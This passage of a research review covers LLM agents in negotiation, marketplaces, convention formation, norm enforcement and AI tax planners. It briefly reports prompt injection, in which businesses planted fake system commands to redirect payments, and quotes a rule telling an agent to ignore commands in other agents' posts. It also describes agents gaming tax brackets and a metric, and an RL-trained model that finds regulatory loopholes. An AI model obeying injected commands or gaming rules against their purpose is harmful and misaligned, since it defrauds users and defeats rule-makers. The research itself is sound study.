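Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar pattern with older models. Their agents haggled over electronics, vehicles and property, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators they tested, played both buyer and seller, the average sale price was about $1.42 million. Replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised the price by 1 to 2%, while replacing the seller with one lowered it by 7 to 14%. The seller's profit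 would fall by a larger percentage than the price, since the wholesale cost stays the same. These averages cover only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and they mostly reflect the prices of expensive properties.

More capable models don't always win the larger share. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product negotiated the quantity and total payment with a seller who did not. Capability mostly affected the size of the surplus. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier.

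The division of the surplus depended more on which provider made the model. Between models from one provider, the more capable one tended to do better, and swapping their buyer and seller roles moved the split by roughly 17 percentage points. When selling to other providers' top models, though, Alibaba's top Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. An agent may therefore gain against one opponent and lose against another, or do worse as a seller than as a buyer.

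### The advantage of answering first

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market for studying how agents find, negotiate and pay for deals. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers search among 300 businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. The customers want particular dishes from Mexican restaurants or services from contractors, along with features such as outdoor seating. A purchase that lacks anything the customer asked for has no value. Consumer welfare is the value of the successful purchases minus everything the customers paid.

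When the agents received the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Every model did worse with ordinary text search, and longer lists of results lowered welfare further. In the restaurant market, increasing the list from 3 results to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they were shown.

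The agents also favoured whichever business answered first, accepting the first proposal in 60 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was 4.5 times (60% for the first proposal against 13.3% for the third). A business could so gain more from a faster reply than from a lower price or better food. A platform might reduce this advantage by holding all proposals until a deadline, as a call market collects bids before matching them. The more capable models showed little preference for position in a list of search results, so they might also compare proposals more evenly if they saw them in a list.

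Weaker agents were also easier to deceive. Some businesses inserted fake system commands into their descriptions to make customers' agents choose them. Such attacks often redirected all payments to the attacker when the customer's agent ran on GPT-4o or one of two smaller open models, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither the agents nor the businesses learned from earlier sales, so the simulation could not show whether businesses would start competing on speed.

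### How a small advantage can compound

Suppose two traders begin with equal wealth, and a better agent makes one trader's wealth grow 2% more per round than the other's. The ratio between their holdings is then

```
ratio after t rounds = 1.02^t
```

If two agents start with equal wealth and the ratio of one's wealth to the other's grows by 2% each round, that ratio is 1.22 after 10 rounds, 2.69 after 50 and 7.24 after 100. The differences in the Anthropic experiment could produce such a rate. A trader who sells goods worth 15% of their wealth each round, at prices 13% higher than a weaker agent would obtain, gains an extra 2% or so of their wealth each round.

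The gap keeps growing in this way only under two conditions. First, the gain must rise with wealth, which requires the richer trader to reinvest it and find enough additional deals. If the better agent instead added a fixed 2% of the starting wealth each round, the ratio would be 3 after 100 rounds. Second, the weaker trader must fail to catch up. If imitation or a switch to a better agent removed a tenth of the ratio's excess over 1 before each round, the ratio would settle at about 1.24.

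A wealthy owner can strengthen the effect by buying a better model or more computing power, or by hiring lobbyists to press for favourable rules. The gap between agents also affects households, unless the agents trade in an economy separate from the human one. Anthropic asks whether unequal agents might compound existing inequality, but a market that ran for one week is too short to show whether they do.

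### A market that runs for longer

In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) ran a 24-round simulation of 25 agents ten times. The agents came from five model families and started with equal funds. In each round, every agent received tasks, such as analysing data or preparing documents, and had to pay another agent to do them. The others submitted sealed bids. The agent that had posted the task chose a contractor, inspected the work and paid between half and all of the winning bid. Every six rounds, the simulation removed the poorest agent and copied the richest, including its model and skills.

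The agents gradually took on different roles, with some model families doing more work than they commissioned and others mostly commissioning it. Many pairs of agents hired each other, far more often than chance would predict. Trade nevertheless became less concentrated as more pairs did business. The Gini coefficient of wealth is 0 when all agents hold the same amount and close to 1 when one agent holds nearly everything. It was 0.33 at the end, compared with 0.42 in comparison runs where the agents did their own tasks.

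This is some evidence against the idea that trade between unequal agents must widen the gaps between them. But a 2% advantage per round compounds to a ratio of only 1.6 after 24 rounds, so slower compounding could easily have gone unnoticed. Each agent also kept its assigned model, so it could not use its wealth to get a better one. Removing the poorest agents may also have lowered the measured inequality.

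Liu and colleagues also tested replacing agents at six times the normal rate, removing three every three rounds. Both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell sharply, possibly because agents had less time to build a reputation. At the normal rate, agents that paid their contractors a larger share of the agreed price tended to end up richer (a correlation of 0.44), though wealthier agents may simply have found it easier to pay. Another change let agents see which model family a trading partner belonged to. Trade between families collapsed, without the expected improvement in quality or wealth.

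### Whether cheap agents could narrow the gaps

Agents might make bargaining less unequal. Large firms employ professional negotiators, while most consumers lack the training and time to haggle over every purchase. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, point out that buying agents could help consumers find price differences and move between platforms, if the agents have the necessary information. They also say there could be an arms race for better agents, which would favour those with more data, skills and computing power.

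The results on loss-making contracts support the optimistic view. Liang and Xu found most of the improvement between the weakest and middle tiers, so a cheap mid-tier model could protect its owner from most of the worst mistakes. Agents may also fail to use advantages that their owners already have. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes negotiations in which one side had a good alternative or was under little time pressure. The models largely ignored these advantages and conceded more when their position was strong than when it was weak. This would narrow the gap between the parties, but only until the stronger one noticed and took over the negotiation.

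*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people made concessions out of a sense of fairness, whereas language models negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers. Such differences can exist even when total surplus is similar, so an agent that matches the human average in total surplus may still leave its owner with a smaller share.

More direct evidence comes from *Agentic Interactions* (2026), an experiment in which people wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them. If anything, the outcomes varied more than when people bargained with each other. They also depended on who had written the instructions, partly because some people were better at getting an agent to pursue their goals, an ability the paper calls "machine fluency".

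In Liang and Xu's experiment, each agent's instructions stated how costly delay was, and both sides knew the figures. These settings accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design explained. An owner can change the setting for free, but the best choice depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling. Negotiating style can matter too. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that in a tournament, warmer agents tended to do better, while aggressive ones reached deadlock more often.

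In the Anthropic experiment, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on prices, once the analysis accounted for sellers' higher asking prices. The results may differ partly because Claude interviewed the participants and turned their answers into instructions, so they needed less skill at writing their own. If so, interviewing users could narrow the gap in machine fluency, though testing this would require trying both methods with the same people.

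## How agents form and enforce norms

Chupilkin's traders had no say in the rules of their market, but agents can also form norms among themselves. A convention, such as keeping right on the pavement, can spread because everyone does best by doing what the others do. It needs no punishment, because anyone who ignores it is worse off anyway. A norm that people would gain by breaking, such as queuing, usually lasts only if others punish those who break it. Experiments with language models have mostly studied conventions, and there is much less evidence about whether these agents enforce norms.

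### The naming game

The standard experiment on conventions is the naming game, in which agents try to agree on a word for some object without any central authority. In its simplest version, each agent keeps a list of words, which is empty at the start. At each step, chance selects a speaker and a hearer. The speaker says a random word from its list, or makes one up if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that word, both agents delete all their others. If not, the hearer adds it. A run with four agents might go like this:

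| Step | Speaker and hearer | Word | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | Q (made up) | Q | Q | empty | empty |
| 2 | C to D | M (made up) | Q | Q | M | M |
| 3 | A to C | Q | Q | Q | M, Q | M |
| 4 | C to B | Q | Q | Q | Q | M |
| 5 | B to D | Q | Q | Q | Q | M, Q |
| 6 | D to A | Q | Q | Q | Q | Q |

Everyone now says Q, although nobody preferred it. At step 4, C could just as easily have said M. B would then have added M to its list, and the group would have been balanced between the two words.

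Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a variant of this game. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 simultaneously named one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and nothing rewarded agreement beyond the pair. Each agent's instructions included its last five interactions but described the game as one between two players, with no mention of a larger group.

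Groups of agents running each of the four models nevertheless agreed on a single letter. Those using Llama 3, Llama 3.1 (both from Meta) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by round 15, with each agent interacting at least once per round on average. Those using the older Llama 2 took longer. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of 200 agents needed a similar number of rounds, and groups choosing from the whole alphabet also settled on one letter, A, which individual agents already preferred.

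### A bias that no single agent has

In a game with only two names, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. All 40 Llama 3 populations and 36 of the 40 Llama 2 populations also settled on M. For Claude, 26 of 40 populations did, which is weaker evidence of a bias, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

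Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to how agents respond to their early history. An agent repeated its word 99.4% of the time after a match and switched to its partner's word 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. These two habits cannot produce a consensus by themselves, because when a Q player and an M player both switch, they only swap words.

The bias appears at the third interaction. An agent that plays Q while its partner plays M, then switches to M while its next partner plays Q, goes on to choose M 54.9% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history, which plays M against Q and then Q against M, chooses M 84.8% of the time, though it would do so only 45.1% of the time if the model treated the two words alike. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M is 56.3%, and this pair of histories accounts for more than three-quarters of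 the excess over 50%. As M becomes more common, agents that choose it match their partners more often, which increases its advantage.

In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested eleven pairs of words, most of them socially sensitive. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history and then simulated populations from those probabilities. Interaction sometimes strengthened individual agents' preferences and sometimes reversed them. With "her" and "his", individual agents from four models had nearly identical tendencies, but populations of Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

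The bias also grew with group size. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o populations choosing the favoured word rose from 62.6% to 100% as the groups got larger. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tests one agent, or even a few dozen, may therefore misjudge how a large deployment will behave.

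### Why size matters

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains the effect of size with a simple model. Each agent holds a belief x, which is the probability that it will use a given word. When it hears a message y, it moves part of the way towards it:

```
x' = (1 − α)x + αy
```

Here α is the speed of learning, and y is 1 if the speaker used the word and 0 if it used the other one. Suppose every agent begins at 50% for "cat" and 50% for "dog", and α is 0.2. If the speaker happens to say "cat", the listener moves to 60% for "cat" and becomes more likely to say it next time. If the speaker could transmit its whole belief, 50% for each word, the listener would not move. The agents converge because they must express an uncertain belief as a single word, which others treat as evidence.

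In a group of 8, the listener's change moves the average belief by 1.25 percentage points, so a few chance choices can decide the outcome. In a group of 800, it moves the average by only 0.0125 points, and most of these random movements cancel out. A weak preference shared by all the agents accumulates, because it pushes the average in the same direction every time. In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, the results for groups of 8 varied greatly from run to run, whereas groups of 800 consistently chose "cat".

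These models let any agent meet any other. Real agents may deal repeatedly with the same few partners, so local conventions can persist. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) describes naming games among 16 agents on fixed networks, designed to compare how the network's shape and the agents' memory length affect agreement.

### Overturning a convention

A convention formed this way can still be vulnerable. Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on Q or M, then added committed agents that always used the other word. They looked for the smallest number of committed agents that could convert everyone else.

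| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M, the favoured word | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. For comparison, an earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs, with a larger population and a shorter memory, so comparisons between models are rough. The results still suggest that someone who controls a few agents could change what a much larger group does, if the group has settled on a word its model does not favour. The same mechanism could affect more consequential conventions, such as tacit collusion among sellers, which can harm their customers.

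### Agreement that needs no interaction

Agents may also behave alike simply because they share a model or similar training data. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by asking 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Participants could not communicate with each other, and the models had no memory of earlier answers. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, while others were told to match, or avoid matching, an unknown partner's answer. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

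| Goal | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of the same model agreed more than half the time even when they had no reason to match. They could also guess what others would pick. When asked for a number, models answered "1" only 5.8% of the time if any answer would do, but 78.8% of the time if they had to match. Models were worse at giving different answers than at matching, and copies of Google's Gemma 3 agreed 93% of the time even when they were supposed to differ. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models from the same family coordinate better because their outputs vary less.

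Similar behavior among many agents therefore does not show that they have formed a norm. The naming games offer better evidence, because agents that initially chose Q and M equally often could not all have agreed without interacting, and committed minorities changed what the others did. But all 40 populations of one model chose M, which suggests that the model's training largely determined which convention they agreed on, and that the history of each group mattered less.

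Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt even the first of these claims. They point out that the game's code prunes an agent's list of words after a match, so it is trivial that the agent repeats the word. They also showed the game's instructions to 14 models. Most correctly identified a coordination game in which the best move after a success is to repeat it, and many predicted that the players would converge. On this view, the agents may be reproducing textbook results from their training data.

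In their reply, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked models whether they were playing against one partner or a population, and the models always answered one partner. The textbook advice for two players is to keep using a word once it succeeds. Agents that followed this advice would prevent a population from agreeing, because different pairs start with different words. The advice also would not explain why established groups give in to a minority. The reply makes it unlikely that the models were following a memorised script for the whole group, but it does not rule out that training supplied the local habits, such as repeating a successful word, that produce the group's behaviour.

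Conventions among agents may also be hard for people to join. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs played a communication game with pictures and words. Human pairs and model pairs both became more accurate while using shorter messages. Mixed pairs shortened their messages as much as human pairs did, but their accuracy and shared vocabulary lagged behind.

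### Learning from who gets punished

An agent that joins a group can learn an established norm by watching what the group punishes. Suppose it sees ten dealers withdraw a price they had quoted, and other traders then refuse to deal with eight of them. It also sees ten dealers reply slowly, and only one loses business. It can conclude that the group disapproves of withdrawing a quote and tolerates slow replies. It can also estimate the cost of a breach. If withdrawing a quote gains 3 units and a boycott costs 10, a breach is profitable on average only when the chance of a boycott is below 30%.

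In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built reinforcement learners that could see every sanction in their group but otherwise learned independently. One component of each agent classified the behaviour it observed as approved or disapproved, and the agent was also motivated to punish in line with the group. Norms emerged in populations that contained such agents.

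The built-in motive matters because punishing somebody usually takes time or loses the punisher goodwill, while the whole group benefits. A purely self-interested agent would prefer to leave the job to others. The experiment shows how agents can coordinate their sanctions once they have a motive to punish, but it doesn't show that ordinary commercial agents would have one. An agent that learns from sanctions can also learn a bad norm, because if it sees the group punish something harmless, it will learn to punish that too.

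### Normative competence

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, has described what agents would need to take part in such enforcement. People who punish a breach want to know that others will see it the same way, because otherwise they may punish alone or be punished themselves. Groups solve this with what she calls a classification institution, such as a court, a council of elders or a rulebook, which settles for everyone which conduct deserves punishment. Individuals can then do much of the punishing themselves, for example by refusing to trade with the offender.

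In this account, a normatively competent agent can work out which institution its group treats as authoritative, predict how that institution would classify new conduct, and adjust its own behaviour and its sanctions of others to match. Memorising a list of norms is not enough, because the list becomes outdated when the group's norms change. For instance, a trading agent might keep offering a discount that dealers began to regard as cheating after it was trained.

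Early simulations examined why many human norms have no material benefit. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) calls these norms "silly rules", as opposed to important ones such as speed limits. In its simulations, groups with many silly rules that were easy to follow and enforce kept more of their members when people came to believe, wrongly, that few others were willing to punish violations. Silly rules help because they give members more chances to see whether anyone enforces the group's norms. For example, a newcomer might see an occasion to break an important rule only once in 50 encounters, but an occasion to break some rule once in five if the group also has several rules about dress and greetings. If following and enforcing silly rules takes a lot of effort, however, they can do more harm than good.

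*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) and a fuller study by Köster and colleagues, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), tested whether pointless rules help reinforcement learners learn to enforce and follow norms. The agents gathered berries, some of them poisonous, but the harm came so long after eating that the agents had trouble finding its cause. A taboo on the poisonous berries helped because punishment followed immediately. When a second taboo was added on a harmless berry, agents learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably. This extra practice improved the group's results in the middle stages of learning.

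Those agents were simple learners in a small artificial world. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues, 2024), a later study from Hadfield's group, used language-model agents. These agents learned from their peers which of several candidate institutions the group treated as authoritative, and they cooperated more stably than agents without this ability. The designers supplied the institutions, so the study did not test whether agents would create one themselves.

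### Norm enforcement on Moltbook

Researchers can look for enforcement outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes it as a forum that opened in late January 2026, with votes, reputation scores and topic-based communities called submolts. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its owner's behalf.

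In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classed a post as an instruction if it contained words such as "run", "must" or "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. They counted a comment as norm enforcement if it contained a warning such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". Replies to instructions were more likely to contain such warnings than replies to other posts.

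This is weak evidence of a norm. If a post explains how to close a security hole and a reply agrees that the hole is risky, the keyword method counts the reply as enforcement. The sample also has only about one comment for every seven posts. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they could not tell whether any agent carried out the instructions, so it is unknown whether the warnings deterred anybody.

*MoltNet* (2026) comes closer to documenting disapproval among agents. Of 189 submolts, 130 had at least one group of similar posts that appeared to follow a community norm. The study also looked at reactions to posts containing commands for minting digital tokens. Of 60 submolts that discussed this activity but had not been overrun by it, 30 contained complaints about it. Complaints are at most a mild sanction, though, and they may have had no effect on the agents minting tokens.

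An agent's owner may also have told it to object. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes instructions for a cautious Moltbook agent to avoid controversial positions, disengage when another agent proposes something unusual and ignore commands in other agents' posts. Such an agent would be wary before it had learned anything from the group. Researchers could separate the effect of instructions from that of the group by comparing agents with and without these instructions, or by following the same agents over time to see whether they change after a rebuke.

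Some of the supposed agents on Moltbook may be people. Registering an account requires a digital key, which shows that software can post through the account but not who wrote the text. Linking the account to its human operator is optional. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) mentions a data breach that exposed 1.5 million of these keys, and anyone who obtained one could presumably post as that agent. Manik and Wang assume that agents wrote everything in their data. Until somebody checks that assumption, researchers cannot use Moltbook to show that norms arise among agents without human help.

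### How people have changed their own norms

The evidence that AI systems have changed norms among people is clearer. For decades, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to leave parts of a site alone. Crawlers can ignore the request. Most owners let crawlers in because search engines sent them visitors in return, but a crawler that collects training data for a language model may send none.

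Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited 14,000 web domains used in AI training data. They found that in one year, from 2023 to 2024, new robots.txt restrictions closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and over 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service, which site owners can try to enforce in court, restricted 45% of C4. The crawlers mostly follow simple programs, so site owners were reacting more to the AI companies' conduct than to choices made by agents. The restrictions also affect academic researchers and other non-commercial users, who did nothing to provoke them.

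Open-source software projects, which publish their code and accept improvements from strangers, have seen a similar change. Their maintainers, many of them volunteers, had a custom of reading whatever a stranger sent in good faith, which depended on contributions taking some effort to write. In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with AI language tools, largely as a precaution. In May NetBSD, another operating system, began requiring prior written approval for such contributions.

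The curl project, which maintains a program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's reports appeared to be worthless machine-written text, and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Each report still took up several people's time. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. This removed the incentive to send careless reports, but it also ended payment for people who found genuine flaws.

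## Rule-makers and agents that adapt to each other

When the curl project stopped paying for reports of security flaws, it was responding to the behaviour of the people and agents sending them, who could then adapt to the new rule. A rule-maker who anticipates this adaptation can choose a rule based on the results it will have once everyone has adjusted. Researchers have mostly studied this problem through taxes, because a tax schedule consists of a few numbers and its purpose is fairly easy to write as a formula.

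### A leader and its followers

Let r be a rule, such as a tax rate. Each agent i has a payoff u_i, which depends on the rule, on its own action and on what the others do. The rule-maker has an objective W, such as total income or a measure of equality. The problem then has two levels:

```
agents:      a*(r) = actions at which no agent i can raise u_i
                     by changing its own action alone, given r
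rule-maker:  r*    = the r with the highest W(r, a*(r))
```

Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The rule-maker is the leader, who commits to a rule first, and the agents are the followers. To evaluate a rule r, the leader must work out a*(r), so it has to solve the agents' problem again for every rule it considers.

Suppose a worker earns 100 units without tax and 1 unit less for each percentage point of tax. At a rate of 20%, income is 80 and the tax raises 16. A rule-maker who wants revenue and treats the income of 80 as fixed would expect a rate of 80% to raise 64. But income would fall to 20, so the tax would still raise 16. The best rate for revenue is 50%, which raises 25. A rule-maker who kept refitting to the latest income figures would never find it, because at any fixed income a higher rate seems to raise more. Performatively stable forecasting models differ from optimal ones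 in the same way.

### Why rules fitted to past behaviour fail

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this argument, now called the Lucas critique. Governments were using statistical models that summarised how people had behaved under earlier policies. Lucas pointed out that people's decisions depend on the policy they face, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. For example, unemployment had been low in the past when inflation was high, so it seemed that a government could create jobs by accepting more inflation. But if firms and workers come to expect the inflation, they build it into prices and wages, and the extra jobs disappear.

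Goodhart's law is the observation that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities rely on them for control. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made it in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Suppose a shopping platform notices that sellers who reply quickly also give good service, and starts ranking sellers by reply speed. The sellers' AI agents can then answer every message instantly with a polite but uninformative sentence, so reply speed no longer indicates good service.

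Both problems existed long before AI agents, but a rule fitted to past behavior could stop working sooner when the software it governs can adapt within hours. A speed limit on trading or a sanction on colluding pricing agents might fail in this way if the rule-maker based it on how the agents behaved without it.

### The AI Economist

One answer to the Lucas critique is to simulate the agents' reactions. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) did this by using reinforcement learning to train both the agents and a planner that taxed them. In the simulated economy, four or ten agents moved around a grid, gathered wood and stone, traded them in a continuous double auction and built houses. Builders earned coins for each house, with skilled builders earning more, and every action took effort. Each run covered ten tax years. The planner set tax rates for seven income brackets at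 the start of each year, and the simulation shared the revenue equally among the agents at the end. The planner could see incomes and trades, but not the agents' skill.

The planner pursued one of two objectives in each experiment. The first was the agents' average utility, with more weight on those with low incomes. An agent's utility rises with its coins and falls with its effort. The second was equality multiplied by productivity, where productivity is total income and equality is the Gini coefficient reversed so that a higher number means more equality.

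Learning on both levels at once is unstable because every change in taxes alters what the agents should do, and the behaviour of agents who are still learning misleads the planner about the effects of its taxes. In a preprint of the study, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) describe staggering the training. The agents first learned to work without taxes. They then faced random tax rates, initially capped at 10%, and the planner began to optimise only later. Welfare still oscillated considerably early in training, and the planner did not improve at all if it began optimising too soon.

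Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best marginal rate, meaning the share of the next coin earned that goes in tax:

```
marginal rate at income z = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)
```

G is the value the rule-maker puts on an extra coin for people earning more than z, relative to an extra coin for an average person. The number a describes how many people earn about z compared with how many earn more. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra coin. With G = 0.25 and a = 2, for instance, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 30%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 11%.

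In a simple economy with 100 agents, where each agent chose its hours once and nobody traded, the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes as the formula. The formula is correct in that economy, so the match was a useful check on the planner. In the grid economy with four agents, the planner's taxes scored more than 8% higher than the formula's on weighted utility and 12% higher on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%. The formula was a strong baseline because Zheng and colleagues searched for the elasticity that made it perform best.

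That elasticity was about 3, whereas a standard regression on the simulated taxes and incomes gave 0.87. The mismatch came largely from trade. When the planner raised the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. The prices of both fell, so the gatherers earned less, even though their incomes were far below that bracket. The Saez formula assumes that one person's reaction to a tax does not affect anyone else's income.

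With four agents, the planner learned taxes whose highest marginal rates applied, on average, to incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with the lowest rates in the brackets on either side. The schedules were similar across repeated runs in one setting but quite different across settings. There is therefore little reason to expect a schedule learned in one simulated economy to suit another.

### How the agents gamed the brackets

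High-earning agents learned to move income between tax years. If the marginal rate were 60% between 39 and 160 coins and 10% everywhere else, an agent that earned 150 coins in each of two years would pay 141 coins in total. If it earned 300 in one year and nothing in the other, it would pay 90.5, because much of its income would fall above the 60% bracket. Zheng and colleagues saw no such behaviour under a version of the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income and agents pay more tax if their income is uneven.

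This gaming was legal within the simulation, and the agents could not hide income. The planner's taxes still produced higher welfare than the others tested, because the planner had learned its rates while the agents were exploiting them. A planner trained against agents with steady incomes would have overestimated its revenue.

The project's first preprint, *The AI Economist* (2020), also tested a learned tax policy on human participants. The policy balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez formula, and scored higher on welfare weighted towards low earners. This is modest evidence that a tax policy learned in simulation can work for people, at least in a game. Zheng and colleagues did not intend their conclusions for real economies. The review *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) states the general limit that such results are only as good as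 the model's plausibility and fit to data.

The same review describes a planner that changed its approach as the agents' behaviour changed. It could reward or penalise agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The planner began by rewarding cooperation. As cooperation spread, rewarding it took more resources, so the planner switched to punishing betrayal.

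### The LLM Economist

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the reinforcement learners with language models. They simulated up to 100 workers with a small Llama model and gave each one a skill level and a short biography based on US census data. One worker was an entrepreneur who saw high taxes as a punishment for success. Each worker chose its weekly hours and, in one version, also judged whether it was satisfied with its taxes. A planner running on the same model read the results and changed the tax brackets' rates by up to 20 percentage points at the start of each tax year.

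The planner did better when it changed taxes less often:

| Steps in a tax year | Share of the best attainable welfare |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

Workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to new taxes. With shorter years, the planner judged each tax schedule while workers were still adjusting to it. The runs with short years were also shorter overall, but the planner had at least 23 years in every case, so a lack of attempts probably does not explain the difference. The planner's score fell from 84.9% to 63.0% when its instructions left out the sentence telling it to settle on taxes that had worked well.

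With seven brackets, the planner's taxes raised welfare by 93% over the actual US rates. By searching around the planner's solution, Karten and colleagues found another schedule that raised it by 114%. They label this schedule Saez, but they found it by trial and error because they could not estimate the elasticity that the Saez formula requires in this setting. In a simpler version with three brackets, a schedule based on the formula itself also beat the planner. Karten and colleagues claim in the abstract that the planner improved on Saez taxes, but neither comparison supports this. The percentages depend on how the simulation scales welfare, so a 93% gain does not mean that people would be nearly twice as well off. The result is still notable for a small model that learned only from its instructions and the record of earlier attempts.

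Other researchers have varied the set-up. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model acts as the government and revises tax rates each round as simulated households respond. *ADAGE* (2025) uses a more detailed economy with banks and firms, in which a learned tax policy gave households higher welfare than no taxes. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) extends the problem from one rule-maker to several. When agents can choose where to do business, each rule-maker has to consider what the others will do as well as how its own agents will react.

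### Closing one loophole after another

Tax planners in these simulations can change rates but cannot add a clause against gaming. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied rules that gain such clauses over time. They built 72 simulated rule systems, in areas such as finance and healthcare, and used reinforcement learning to train a language model to score well under each, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever the model found a strategy that complied with the rules but defeated their purpose, the simulation added a rule forbidding it, and training continued.

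In 32 of the systems, the rules were real regulations without the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. The model rediscovered about 61% of these loopholes, compared with 54% for the best method that searched without retraining the model. The other 40 systems were invented to test whether the behaviour extended beyond historical cases. Each patch redirected the search towards subtler loopholes, so the cycle of exploitation and patching did not stabilise.

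Language models simulated the consequences and matched strategies to loopholes, though people who checked samples of both steps mostly agreed with the results. The simulated rules could only be patched, whereas a legislature could replace a rule entirely. The experiment is therefore better evidence that patching alone can fail than that rule-makers always lose.

### What delay does

Waiting for agents to settle gives a rule-maker better evidence about a rule, as the tax-year results show. But if the harm that the rule is meant to control grows in the meantime, waiting has a cost. A small invented example shows how large it can be. Let w(t) be the amount by which harm exceeds its normal level in period t, so that a negative value means less harm than normal:

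```
w(t+1) = 1.1 × w(t) − 0.4 × w(t−1−d)
```

The first term makes harm reinforce itself, so it grows by 10% a period if nobody intervenes. The second is the rule-maker's response, which depends on harm d + 1 periods earlier, where d is the further delay. Suppose harm is normal until it jumps to 10 units above normal in period 0.

| Delay | Long-run factor per period | What happens to the 10 units |
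|---|---|---|
| No response | 1.10 | Harm reaches 26 units after 10 periods and 67 after 20 |
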